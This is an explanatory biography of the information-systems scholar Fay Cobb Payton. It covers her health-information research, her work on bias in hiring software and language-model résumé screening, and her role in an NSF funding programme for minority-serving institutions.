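# Fay Cobb Payton: career, research and views on fairness in computing and health AI

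## Education, industry work and the years at NC State

Fay Cobb Payton is an American scholar of information systems, the study of how organisations and people use computing and data. She joined the faculty of North Carolina State University (NC State) in 1998, later ran programmes at the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, and now directs a data institute at Rutgers University–Newark. Other writers mostly cite her on fairness in hiring software, in who takes part in and benefits from new technology, and in artificial intelligence for health care.

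Health disparities and algorithmic bias are recurring subjects in Payton's work. Health disparities are differences in illness, care or survival between social groups that result from disadvantage. Algorithmic bias is systematic error in a computer system's outputs that disadvantages one group, as when a program that ranks job applicants scores women below equally qualified men. Payton worked on health disparities long before she wrote about algorithmic bias. Her early research dealt with health records, home care and the networks that hospitals built to share data.

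### Education and work in industry

Payton earned her first two degrees through a dual-degree engineering programme in Atlanta. The PhD Project (2021), an organisation that recruits minority professionals into business doctorates, lists them as a bachelor's in industrial and systems engineering from the Georgia Institute of Technology and a bachelor's in accounting from Clark Atlanta University. She then earned an MBA at Clark Atlanta, in decision systems according to Rutgers University – Newark's *Fay Cobb Payton, Ph.D* and in decision sciences according to the PhD Project.

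Payton gives the fullest account of how she came to computing in *Oral-History:Fay Cobb Payton*, an interview that the social scientist Roli Varma conducted on 14 December 2020 for ETHW, a wiki on the history of engineering. She attended a high school for future physicians and found during clinical rotations that she could not stomach surgery. A teacher noticed that she liked the data side of medicine and put her in front of a computer. As a summer intern at a national laboratory, she worked on readings from sensors that measured employees' exposure to hazards. She first entered the data, and then her supervisor had her write code to check whether the readings followed a bell curve and to identify outliers. Industrial engineering suited her interest in data. She described it to Varma as a discipline of statistical modelling, engineering economics, simulation, process improvement and human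 factors, and said she could not have done any of this without a computer.

After years of student placements, she went to work at IBM, where her training covered software design and hardware specification. Connected Learning Summit's *Fay Cobb Payton*, a 2020 conference biography, also lists Ernst & Young/Cap Gemini and the publisher Time Inc. as employers, and the Rutgers page lists her roles as engineer, developer and consultant. Before her doctorate, she also built forecasts from large data sets with ARIMA models. These predict the next value in a series, such as monthly sales, from a weighted combination of its past values and the model's past errors, usually after the analyst has removed any trend. Such forecasts depend on the quality of the historical data, and Payton told Varma that she stayed with the subject of data quality from then on.

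She liked the work more than corporate life. She recalled that the environment was rigid and that the problems she worked on left little room for combining disciplines, which she enjoyed. She saw few Black women in leadership. She had mentors to advise her but no sponsor, by which she meant a senior person who helps someone advance. In the same interview, she called academic life isolating and short of resources compared with industry, and said interdisciplinary work was risky for anyone still seeking tenure. She responded by forming a core team of colleagues from other departments who shared her interests.

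### Doctoral work and the health information networks

Payton earned her doctorate in information and decision systems, with a specialty in health care systems, at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland. She received the degree in 1997, according to NC State University's *Fay Cobb Payton*.

Her doctoral research combined financial and clinical records. She told ETHW that the aim was to use both to deliver care to people whom existing services did not reach. She helped design and assess home care applications for patients with HIV, many of them socially isolated at the time, and for people with Alzheimer's disease and their caregivers. She also studied comorbidity, the tendency of certain diseases to occur together in a patient, and what it implied for the cost of care and the length of hospital stays. A systems engineer on her doctoral committee kept asking how far the findings would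 generalise. Payton took this to mean that she had to understand the setting her data came from, and she traces her habit of asking about the context of any finding to those questions.

ComputerLink, an experimental home-care network of the 1990s, let housebound people use a computer to look up health information, exchange messages and get help with decisions. Brennan (1997) reviewed a decade of such trials in *The ComputerLink Projects* and concluded that people with no experience of computers could and would use them to keep in touch with peers and professionals. They used the communication services most often.

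Payton also wrote *How a Community Health Information Network Is Really Used* with Patricia Flatley Brennan, who held a joint post in nursing and engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the main professional society for computing. A community health information network is a shared electronic system through which local organisations such as hospitals, clinics and insurers exchange data. The article's main finding was that people's use of such a system does not always match what they say about it. This matters when evaluating a network, because a survey of satisfied users can overstate how much they rely on it or misidentify the parts they rely on.

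In *Lessons learned from three interorganizational health care information systems*, published in *Information & Management*, Payton (2000) compared three CHINs in the American Midwest. Airlines, banks and retailers already ran systems that crossed company boundaries, and hospitals were now paying to join their own. To find which factors had most affected implementation, she reconstructed each network's history from executive interviews, memoranda, internal documents and software demonstrations. She drew up guidelines for practitioners and predicted that the World Wide Web and electronic commerce would continue to confront large health care infrastructures.

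The mix of evidence was sensible, given what she and Brennan had found about self-report. Memoranda written at the time can correct an executive's later memory, and a demonstration shows whether the software does what its owners describe. But three cases from one region cannot show how often networks ran into trouble or whether the same factors mattered elsewhere in the country.

American Medical News (2004) reported that CHINs had taken in tens of millions of dollars from foundations and vendors and then stalled. Overhage, a physician it interviewed, blamed the stall on the lack of a business plan for when the initial money and enthusiasm ran out. A hospital executive who had helped found a network in South Bend, Indiana, named cost and cooperation as the biggest issues. Both explanations concern the organisations, which Payton had chosen to study, more than the technology.

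### Ranks at NC State

Many biographies of Payton are undated, and they disagree about her title. NC State's own page has the heading "Emeritus Professor" above an older text that describes her as a serving professor. *Fay Cobb Payton, PhD, MBA*, a biography for a 2014 conference of the CDC, the US public health agency, lists her as an assistant professor from 1998 to 2005 and an associate professor from 2005. In the US, this promotion usually brings tenure, a permanent post.

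She was still an associate professor in 2014. By 11 October 2017, when The PhD Project (2017) announced an award to her, she was a full professor with tenure. NC State University's *Fay Cobb Payton Inducted into Ph.D. Project's Hall of Fame* (2017) gave the same rank three days later. A list of award winners from NCWIT, the National Center for Women & Information Technology, seems to put the promotion earlier, because it calls her "Professor" under 2013. But the list runs to 2021 and also gives her an NC State title that the university says was announced in December 2016, so her entry was probably updated later.

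She became professor emerita, a title universities give to retired professors, after 2020. Poole College of Management (2020), NC State's business school, still called her a professor on 5 November 2020, as did Varma in the December interview. blackcomputeHER's *Fay Cobb Payton*, an undated biography from her later time at the Kapor Center, uses "Professor Emerita".

The PhD Project dates the start of her academic career to 1996, a year before her doctorate and two years before the first post listed in her CDC biography. Doctoral students sometimes take teaching posts before they finish, which may explain the gap.

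### Teaching, administration and editing

At NC State, Payton taught information systems, information technology and analytics to business students. SAS Institute, a statistical software company based near the university, made her its first SAS Institute Fellow for bringing analytics into her classroom. She also won two of the university's Alumni Extension Awards ("extension" is the American term for work that brings a university's knowledge to the public). According to her CDC biography, while teaching she also researched health disparities, particularly HIV, and Black college students were one of the main groups she studied. Her research grants supported undergraduate and graduate students, according to Small Business Advocate's *Fay Cobb Payton*.

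In 2010 the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, selected Payton for a fellowship that prepares academics for senior administration. She shadowed university leaders in the United States and abroad. According to NC State University, her subjects were academic review, interdisciplinary graduate research and the effect of universities on their local economies. She also helped a historically Black institution plan its health care research, according to the CDC. In a separate fellowship at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, she worked on data management, technology and communications for a study of health disparities.

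Payton became an editor of the journal *Health Systems* in 2011. She has also been an associate editor of *Decision Sciences*, which covers how businesses make decisions; *The DATA BASE for Advances in Information Systems*; and *Information Technology & People*, which covers the social side of computing. An editor decides which submissions deserve outside review and which of those the journal will publish. An associate editor typically handles the papers in one specialty, chooses the reviewers, weighs their reports and recommends a verdict. This work is mostly invisible, but it gives editors some say over which questions researchers in their field take seriously.

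Payton's guest editing included a special issue of the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems*, which she, Paré and colleagues introduced in *Health Care IT: Process, People, Patients and Interdisciplinary Considerations* (2011). The subtitle could also describe much of her own research up to then.

Counts of her publications vary widely. The CDC biography credits her with 40 publications and book chapters, The PhD Project with more than 100 journal and conference papers three years later, and Rutgers University – Newark with more than 150 items today. The increase after 2014 is too steep to come from new work alone, so the biographies appear to count different things, probably because only some include conference papers. Her book, *Leveraging Intersectionality: Seeing and Not Seeing*, collects her research on education and careers in science and technology.

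### The PhD Project and other honours

Payton's longest commitment outside her own university has been to the PhD Project. The KPMG Foundation, the accounting firm's charitable arm, started it in 1994 to draw more minority students into business by increasing the number of minority professors. Payton joined that year, while she was a doctoral student. She was often the only Black woman in the room. In the ETHW interview, she recalled that when she stepped into a lift with several other Black people and pressed the button for her department's floor, a professor laughed and told her she had the wrong one.

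In 1996 she served on the founding committee of the project's association for doctoral students in information systems. She later chaired or co-chaired it for five years and persuaded leading scholars in the field to come and meet the students. In 1999 she and Cynthia Jackson published a paper on the difficulties that the project's students faced in information systems doctorates. They gathered the students' views with a group decision support system, meeting software that lets participants enter comments at the same time. The PhD Project counts the paper among the first peer-reviewed studies of the programme.

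The organisation elected her to its Hall of Fame in 2017, one of three people that year, for her service as a presenter, mentor and adviser. It reported at the time that the number of minority business professors in the United States had grown from 294 to 1,409 since its founding, and took credit for the increase. The figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how much of the growth was due to the project rather than to other changes in university hiring over the same 23 years.

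NCWIT had already given her its Mentoring Award for Undergraduate Research in 2013. The award goes to faculty who offer undergraduates good research opportunities and recruit women and minority students into computing. Margaret Martonosi, a computer scientist at Princeton, was another of the four winners that year.

In 2016 the North Carolina Technology Association, a trade body, named Payton its Tech Educator of the Year for her classroom teaching. That December, NC State announced her appointment as a University Faculty Scholar, citing her leadership in using research to solve pressing social problems.

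She also received two awards from programmes that recognise people whom technical fields have tended to overlook. She won a National Women of Color STEM award in 2008, according to Small Business Advocate, and the Science Spectrum Trailblazer award in January 2020, from the Black Engineer of the Year Awards (BEYA) conference. According to Poole College of Management's *Poole's Fay Cobb Payton Receives BEYA Award for Exemplary Work in STEM* (2020), the organiser, Career Communications Group, aims to celebrate people "demonstrating outstanding performance" in science and technology. By January 2020 she was on leave at the National Science Foundation, and her published work had turned to the software that screens job applicants.

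## Equity in hiring software and in the computing workforce

### Microaggressions and Black computing faculty

Before Payton wrote about hiring software, she studied why universities struggle to recruit and keep Black computing faculty. In 2018 she published a paper on microaggressions in the *Journal of Negro Education* with Lynette Yarger of Pennsylvania State University and Anthony Pinter of the University of Colorado Boulder. Microaggressions are brief, everyday slights, intended or not, that communicate hostility or insensitivity towards a person or group. The professor who told Payton that she had pressed the wrong button in the lift committed one by this definition. Payton and her co-authors focused on faculty, whereas earlier research had looked at the effect on students. They cited a survey in which Black academics made up 1.3% of computing faculty at departments that grant doctorates.

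The researchers used text mining, in which software counts words across many documents and looks for patterns, such as words that often appear together. According to NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges Facing Black Computing Faculty*, the documents were 135 news articles published since 2010 in outlets that cover higher education. The paper's abstract instead describes them as "scholarly and academic publications", which would be a different kind of evidence. The analysis found five topics: race and jobs, race and gender, family life, tenure, and dialogue. Its three broader themes were how common microaggressions are, how the media cover them, and what the researchers called "post-aggression".

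The paper concludes that Black faculty face a "service tax" because universities ask them to sit on more hiring committees and diversity projects than their colleagues, which takes time from the work that counts most towards promotion. It also finds that microaggressions isolate Black faculty, much as they isolate Black students.

Text mining can find a complaint that recurs on many campuses, which a few interviews might miss. But editors choose which stories to run, and a bitter dispute is more newsworthy than an uneventful career. The articles cannot show how many Black academics have had these experiences, or how their committee hours compare with those of colleagues at the same rank. Payton said that isolation "likely contributes" to departures and that this matched what she and her co-authors had seen in their own careers. To test whether isolation contributes, researchers would need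 employment records and surveys of both people who left and people who stayed.

### *Leveraging Intersectionality*

Payton (2014), in *Leveraging Intersectionality*, had already set her collected papers alongside prompts for discussion and action, aimed at universities and companies.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" for the idea that identities such as race and gender shape a person's experience in combination, not separately. A company that counts its women and its Black employees separately, for example, can report progress on both while employing hardly any Black women. In NC State's *Intersectionality* (2014), an interview about the book, Payton said very little work on inclusion in science and technology had taken this perspective. The book's subtitle, *Seeing and Not Seeing*, refers partly to differences that are not physical, such as ways of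 thinking. She also described innovations that people did not use as intended because the innovators had not understood the neighbourhood or culture. Five years later, she and her co-authors made a similar argument about hiring software.

### The 2019 paper on hiring software

In December 2019, Yarger, Payton and Neupane published *Algorithmic Equity in the Hiring of Underrepresented IT Job Candidates*, a conceptual paper with no new data about the software that companies use to find, screen and rank applicants. They started from evidence that human recruiters discriminate, citing a review of 28 field experiments in which researchers had sent employers matched applications from fictitious candidates. White applicants in these experiments had received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants since 1989.

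The paper defines equity as "freedom from bias", and also as giving all skilled specialists access to technology careers in inclusive workplaces where they can succeed. These are different standards. A program could meet a narrow version of the first by scoring identical résumés identically, while the company still employed few Black engineers because few applied or many soon left.

To put equity into practice, Payton and her coauthors turned to design justice, a framework by the scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock. Designers using it consider who gets to design, whom they design for or with, what values they build in, how they frame the problem, where the work takes place, who owns and profits from the result, and what stories people tell about how it came about. Payton and her coauthors call their own approach feminist design thinking, which makes equity between groups an aim of the design itself.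 In NC State's *Design Approach May Help Fix Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Payton explained that developers would consider women, Black people and Latino people as part of their audience while creating an algorithm. The framework's questions can expose an assumption early, when it is easy to change, but they do not provide a way to measure equity or decide when a program is fair enough to release.

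The authors then described four commercial tools as examples of design justice:

- Blendoor removes names, photos and dates from candidates' profiles before employers see them.
- GapJumpers has applicants complete a work task anonymously and gives the employer a ranking by performance.
- Interviewing.io lets students practise technical interviews anonymously and passes the best performers on to employers. The company reported that 38% of its university candidates came from under-represented backgrounds.
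- Textio scores the wording of job advertisements and suggests changes. It might replace "rock star", which attracts more men, with "high performer".

This part of the paper is generous to the vendors, relying largely on what their tools are meant to do. It barely applies Costanza-Chock's question about ownership, which includes how communities might gain control of design. Yarger and colleagues did acknowledge that there was not yet empirical evidence on whether such software helped or hindered efforts to diversify the technology field. They also cited a study in which participants thought human hiring decisions were fairer than algorithmic ones because they expected a program to judge by keywords and miss qualities that are hard to quantify.

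For auditing software after it is built, the authors borrowed five kinds of bias from a 2017 Microsoft paper by Chou and colleagues:

- Dataset bias: the training data leaves out part of the population, as when a voice recogniser trained on men fails for women.
- Association bias: the data contains a cultural stereotype, and the model repeats it. A translation program may assume that a doctor is male.
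- Automation bias: an automated decision overrides social and cultural considerations, as when a photo filter "beautifies" every face towards a European ideal.
- Interaction bias: users teach the system to behave badly, for example by feeding a chatbot sexist language.
- Confirmation bias: personalisation relies on crude assumptions about a group, so that only men see advertisements for executive jobs.

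Two of these labels can confuse readers from other fields. Psychologists use "automation bias" for people's tendency to trust machines too much, and "confirmation bias" for the tendency to favour evidence that supports what they already believe.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The paper's main example of hiring data reproducing past exclusion is an experimental tool at Amazon. Dastin (2018) first reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team worked on software to score applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training data covered ten years of applications, most of them from men.

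The models learned to give little weight to skills that were common among applicants, such as writing code. They favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured". They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

A program can learn this without any record of an applicant's sex. Suppose a company had 900 male and 100 female applicants, and hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The word "women's" appeared on half of the women's résumés and none of the men's. Of the applicants with the word on their résumés, 10% were hired, compared with 19.5% of everyone else. A program trained to predict past hiring would therefore count the word against an applicant.

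Yarger and colleagues mention the common repair of duplicating data from under-represented groups or giving it more weight. In the invented company, including each woman's résumé nine times would balance the sexes, but applicants with the word would still have a success rate of 10%, against about 17% for the rest. This repair helps when a program has seen too few women to judge them accurately, but it cannot correct the company's past decisions.

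Amazon edited its models to ignore the terms it had found, but could not be sure the models would not discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017. Yarger and colleagues date this to October 2018, when Dastin's article appeared. They also say the algorithm was systematically excluding women, which goes further than Dastin's account. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, so Amazon had reasons besides gender bias to abandon it.

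### Who builds the software

The paper's central argument can be put in three steps:

1. Software encodes the assumptions of the people who make it.
2. Those people come from few social groups.
3. So employing a wider range of people to build it, and making equity an aim of the design, will reduce its bias.

The workforce figures that Yarger and colleagues cite, from 2018 or earlier, support the claim that people from only a few groups build software. Women held 24% of technical jobs in the United States, and Black and Latino workers made up 5% of the workforce. At Facebook, the share of women in technical roles had risen only from 16% to 17% despite recruitment drives. *No computation without representation* (2020) similarly argues that fairness researchers pay close attention to harms against women and minorities, yet their own field includes few people from those groups.

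The link between who builds software and how biased it is is weaker. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 machine learning engineers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The researchers randomly gave some engineers representative training data and others data with realistic gaps in who was included. They compared the predictions with real test scores and checked whether changing only a person's recorded gender changed the prediction.

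Biased data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that programs were less biased if they were written by women, minority engineers, or engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test of associations between gender and careers. However, two men's programs tended to make similar errors. Averaging their predictions kept those errors, while averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program cancelled out some of them and improved the result. This supports mixed teams, but for a different reason from the one Yarger and colleagues gave.

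The experiment also suggests that engineers need technical skill, as well as the aim of equity, to reduce bias. A simple reminder about bias made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood a short technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not understand it.

Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the result is better evidence about gender than about the groups at the centre of Payton's work. Cowgill and colleagues also chose the task and supplied the data. In a company, developers may help decide what to predict and which records to use, and a more varied team might object to using ten years of mostly male résumés. That possibility is the strongest argument for diverse teams, and the experiment could not test it.

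### Blind hiring

Blendoor and GapJumpers are based on the idea that employers cannot discriminate on information they do not have. A French trial, described in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015), shows how this can go wrong. The researchers worked with the state employment agency, which invited firms with more than fifty employees to take part, and 62% accepted, according to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*. For a random selection of these firms' vacancies, the agency removed names, ages, addresses and other identifying details from the résumés it sent. For the rest, it sent ordinary résumés.

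Minority candidates did worse when their résumés were anonymous. With ordinary résumés, their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates. With anonymous ones, the gap was about 13 points. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. The researchers attributed this to the kind of firms that took part, which had volunteered and already tended to look favourably on minority candidates. When these firms knew a candidate's background, they seemed more willing to overlook gaps in employment. They could still see those employment gaps on anonymous résumés, but no longer knew the candidate's background. The government abandoned the policy in 2015.

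A compulsory scheme would also reach firms that discriminate against minorities, where anonymity might help. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* concludes that anonymous applications can reduce some barriers but are no universal remedy. The French result is relevant to Blendoor because its customers also choose to take part, and companies that pay for a diversity tool may resemble the French firms. Blendoor does remove dates, which could hide some employment gaps. GapJumpers replaces the first look at a résumé with a skills test, so the French trial is less relevant to it.

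### Language models that screen résumés

Employers now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to assess applicants. Researchers audit these models by submitting applications that differ only in a name or another clue to the applicant's background.

The direction of bias has changed since Payton's paper. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to a telephone interview. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92 points. Models released from 2024 onwards showed either no significant racial gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that the shift came from changes in how developers train models after the initial learning from text, though their audit did not test the cause.

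Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically reliable difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference. The models also recognised obvious bias tests and gave identical candidates identical ranks, so a simple audit may provide little evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

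Gaps can return under more realistic conditions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that interview rates differed by up to 12% when prompts included details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Adjusting the models' internal representations of race and gender kept the gaps below 2.5%. Results also vary by model. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), an audit of mid-sized open models on 332,044 Indian job advertisements, reports callback rates for women ranging from 1.4% to 87.3%.

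Averages can also hide bias that depends on a combination of race and gender, the kind of combination Payton's book was about. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an audit in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. An average for all Black applicants could make those models look fair because the lower and higher scores could offset each other.

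Removing names does not hide an applicant's background from a language model. Yarger and colleagues warned that hobbies, addresses and colleges can reveal it, and later tests support this warning. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave 18 models anonymised résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The models could identify ethnicity and gender very accurately from languages, activities and hobbies, and they favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and White men. Asking a model to explain its decision sometimes made the disparities larger.

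In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept the listed languages the same on 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. Nine models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time, but this had no detectable effect on whom they shortlisted. The models appeared severely biased when the researchers forced them to choose between two résumés, but the bias disappeared when ties were allowed. The two teams used different models, countries and clues, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they show that a model can often infer a person's background, but whether this affects its decisions depends on the setting.

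Textio's premise that the wording of an advertisement matters may also apply to machines. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at a Japanese recruitment company, found that six small models recommended women less strongly for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive". Cooperative wording partly reversed the effect. However, the researchers stated each candidate's gender and found that these explicit labels were the main cause of the differences. The job titles also changed with the wording.

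Yarger and colleagues recommended auditing the software and keeping human expertise in hiring. A person who reviews or can change a system's recommendations may be a weak safeguard. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 participants followed a moderately biased system's advice up to 90% of the time. The case for audits has grown stronger. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

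### Diversity and profit

Payton has also made a business case for equity, saying in NC State's announcement of the hiring paper that there was "ample evidence" that a diverse, inclusive workforce improves a company's bottom line. The paper relies partly on a 2015 study of 366 public companies by the consultancy McKinsey. Companies with the most ethnic and racial diversity were 35% more likely to have financial returns above their industry's norm, and those with the most gender diversity were 15% more likely.

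The study found a correlation, which could arise because profitable companies can spend more on recruitment or attract a wider range of applicants. It also compared whole companies, so it provides little evidence on whether mixed teams of engineers write better hiring software.

This kind of correlation is weaker support than "ample evidence" suggests. But Payton's case for fair hiring does not depend on higher profits, since she also told NC State that she and her co-authors were "simply looking for equity".

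## Inclusive innovation: the National Science Foundation, the Kapor Center and Rutgers–Newark

Inclusive innovation aims to widen the range of people who take part in and benefit from research, new technology and new companies. Payton has worked on it as a program director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), as an executive at the Kapor Center, and at Rutgers University–Newark, where her job title once included "Inclusive Innovation".

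### What the term covers

"Inclusive innovation" has no settled definition. Coyle and Selvi (2024), in *Making innovation more inclusive*, trace the term to research on low-income countries. Development economists used it to mean innovation that benefits excluded people, while management scholars focused more on what companies could sell to them. Policymakers in richer countries now use it to mean taking part in innovation as well as benefiting from it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wants governments to remove the barriers that keep some people, firms and regions out of innovation.

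An invention can meet one of these aims and miss the other. Tata Motors priced its Nano at $2,500, which let more people buy a car but did not change who designed cars. An expensive medical device from a start-up with diverse founders would widen participation in inventing but not access to the product. Coyle and Selvi cite an American study of children with high maths scores in third grade, at about age eight, which found that those from high-income families were more likely to become inventors. Talent alone therefore does not decide who invents, though the comparison cannot show whether schooling, money or contacts make the difference.

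Jeffrey Robinson, a business professor who later became interim chancellor at Rutgers–Newark, defines inclusive innovation by who takes part. In Rutgers Business School's *New regional innovation hub to accelerate tech, enhance diversity in entrepreneurship*, he said the visionaries, entrepreneurs and gatekeepers of technology should be "as diverse as our nation". Gatekeepers include the people who decide which ideas get money, as Payton did at NSF. The university also used the term in the name of a programme with Fiserv, a financial technology company. According to Rutgers-Newark's *Leader with History of Boosting Local Economy Named Associate Director*, the programme was meant to offer students scholarships and mentoring, and give them and local businesses a place to develop new ventures.

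Diversity in hiring is a narrower aim than inclusive innovation, though people often confuse the two. Earl, De Fuentes and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive innovation and how it can be measured*, observe that organisations tend to measure inclusive innovation with staffing figures, and argue that it should involve people in the community as well as employees. Fairness in algorithms also differs from inclusive innovation. A company's staff could mirror the population and its program could detect skin cancer equally well on dark and light skin, but many patients would gain nothing from the program if only wealthy hospitals could afford it.

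### Program director at NSF

NSF employs some program directors permanently and borrows others from universities for a few years, which it calls a rotation. A program director chooses outside experts to review research proposals, runs their meetings and recommends which proposals to fund. The reviewers only advise, so a program director can depart from their ranking. A division director must agree, and a grants officer makes the final award. Program directors also help write solicitations, which invite proposals and state who may apply. A solicitation can matter more than any single award because its eligibility rules exclude some applicants before review.

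Payton served in the Division of Computer and Network Systems, part of NSF's computing directorate. She was at NSF by January 2020 and was a program director in the division when the directorate launched its programme for minority-serving institutions that November. Her biographies do not give start or end dates for her rotation. By February 2024, NSF no longer listed her among that programme's contacts. According to an undated biography from Brookings, a Washington think tank, she returned to NSF as an "Expert" after her time as program director.

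Payton received the NSF Director's Award in 2020, according to blackcomputeHER. She also worked on research into health technology and artificial intelligence, a letter inviting proposals about fairness and accountability in AI, and cloud computing partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Rutgers University – Newark and blackcomputeHER. Cloud computing lets researchers rent processing power over the internet, which helps colleges that cannot afford large computers of their own.

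### The programme for minority-serving institutions

A minority-serving institution is a US college or university that serves a large share of students from minority groups, either by history or by enrolment. Historically Black colleges qualify because they opened before 1964 to educate Black Americans, and tribal colleges qualify because a tribe or the federal government chartered them. A Hispanic-serving institution qualifies if at least 25% of its undergraduates are Hispanic. The US has more than 700 such institutions, with about 5 million students.

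Few of their computing researchers were winning grants from NSF's main programmes. In February 2020 the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE) brought more than 90 faculty members from these institutions to a conference to discuss why. ASEE's *2024 NSF CISE Research Expansion Grantees Meeting* (2025) lists the obstacles they reported. The most common was lack of time, often because of heavy teaching. Others did not know which grants existed, had little experience of writing federal proposals or worked at colleges without the staff to help submit them. Those who did get money tended to be junior partners in large projects led by other universities. They were often there to meet the project's diversity requirements and had less of a role in the main research questions.

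The computing directorate, known as CISE, responded with the CISE Minority-Serving Institutions Research Expansion Program, and announced its launch in NSF's *A Message from CISE Leadership* (2020). Payton's biographies credit her with initiating it. The first solicitation, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering Minority-Serving Institutions Research Expansion Program*, supports this, as it lists Payton first, followed by six other program directors in alphabetical order. But the idea also drew on three conferences in 2019 and the one in 2020, where faculty described what they needed.

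At first, only historically Black, Hispanic-serving and tribal institutions could lead a project, and only if they had received no grants from CISE's main programmes in the previous five years. Small grants would pay for planning, equipment and early partnerships, while larger ones would support research with other departments or universities, which CISE hoped would lead the researchers to compete for its ordinary grants. By the last version, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering Research Expansion Program* (2024), CISE had raised the budget and relaxed the rule on earlier funding.

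| | First competition (2021) | Last version (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected budget | $7 million | $10 million |
| Expected awards a year | 10–16 | 15–20 |
| Planning grants | Part of capacity building | $100,000–$200,000 |
| Capacity building | Up to $300,000 | Up to $400,000 |
| Demonstration projects | Up to $500,000 | Up to $600,000 |
| Research partnerships | Up to $1.2 million | Up to $1.2 million |
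| Limit on earlier CISE funding | No award in five years | $2 million in five years |

Under the original rule, a college that won one modest grant from a main programme lost its eligibility, even if it still had no grants office and its faculty still taught full loads. Michelle Rogers, a program director on the first solicitation, told grantees in 2024 that some institutions might not be ready to compete for the main grants after five years.

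The evidence on results is limited. The award numbers in the table are NSF's estimates, and the 59 grantees who attended a meeting in Denver in May 2024 may not have included every grantee. Subrata Acharya, who by then led the programme, said there that the number of minority-serving institutions with CISE funding had risen from 78 to 89 in a year. That count covers all of CISE's grants, so this programme may explain only part of the rise. NSF staff also said that early grantees were applying to the main programmes, as intended, but this doesn't show that they won awards.

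NSF no longer accepts proposals for this programme. The 2024 solicitation set deadlines up to 6 February 2026, but the programme's page, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering Research Expansion Program (CISE MSI)*, now marks it as archived, without giving a date, a reason or a successor. Awards could last up to four years, so some projects may still be running.

### Should research money depend on the type of institution?

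The programme closed during wider cuts to this kind of funding. In 2025 NSF cancelled hundreds of grants on diversity and on misinformation, Eos reported. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, wrote that its efforts to broaden participation in science should not prefer some groups over others. According to NSF, he had earlier helped lead the federal Council for Inclusive Innovation, which aimed to write a national strategy for bringing more people into innovation. *Unraveling federal award terminations* (2026) reports that NSF had ended more than 1,600 projects across all subjects by 8 July 2025.

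The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made the fullest case against targeted funding in *Constitutionality of the National Science Foundation's STEM Programs* (2026). It argued that government may almost never treat people differently by race. To justify an exception, the government must identify specific past discrimination that broke the law and show that using race is necessary to remedy it. A gap between groups is not enough. The office concluded that an NSF teaching programme open only to Hispanic-serving institutions failed both tests, because Congress had made no findings of discrimination and the 25% enrolment threshold was a racial quota.

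The Justice Department reviewed nine programmes and found three entirely unconstitutional. The three account for about $104 million of NSF's $938 million education budget, according to FedScoop's *DOJ finds three federal STEM education programs unconstitutional*. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, replied that courts had for decades allowed the government to encourage minority students to pursue technical careers.

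The CISE programme was not among the nine, but it used the same definition of a Hispanic-serving institution, so the reasoning would apply to that part of the programme. The same lawyers upheld grants to tribal colleges because federal support for tribes rests on a relationship between governments. Historically Black colleges qualify by their founding date and mission, so the objection to enrolment quotas does not directly apply to them. The office's opinions guide federal agencies, but courts can reject them.

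Supporters of targeted funding reply that the system already favours certain institutions. CISE supplies 80% of federal money for computer science research at American universities and colleges. In 2023 that money went to 371 of the country's several thousand institutions. Those 371 included 89 minority-serving institutions, about one in eight of all the minority-serving institutions in the country. A university that already has laboratories, grant writers and light teaching loads can write stronger proposals, win more money and pull further ahead, even if every reviewer is fair.

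These figures only partly support the reply. Minority-serving institutions made up 24% of those with CISE funding, not far below their nearly 30% share of the country's undergraduates. Also, many of the 700 are community colleges that do little research. But a count of institutions gives a college with one small grant the same weight as a university with fifty large ones. To measure how concentrated the funding is, NSF would need to compare the dollars each institution receives with the number of researchers it employs.

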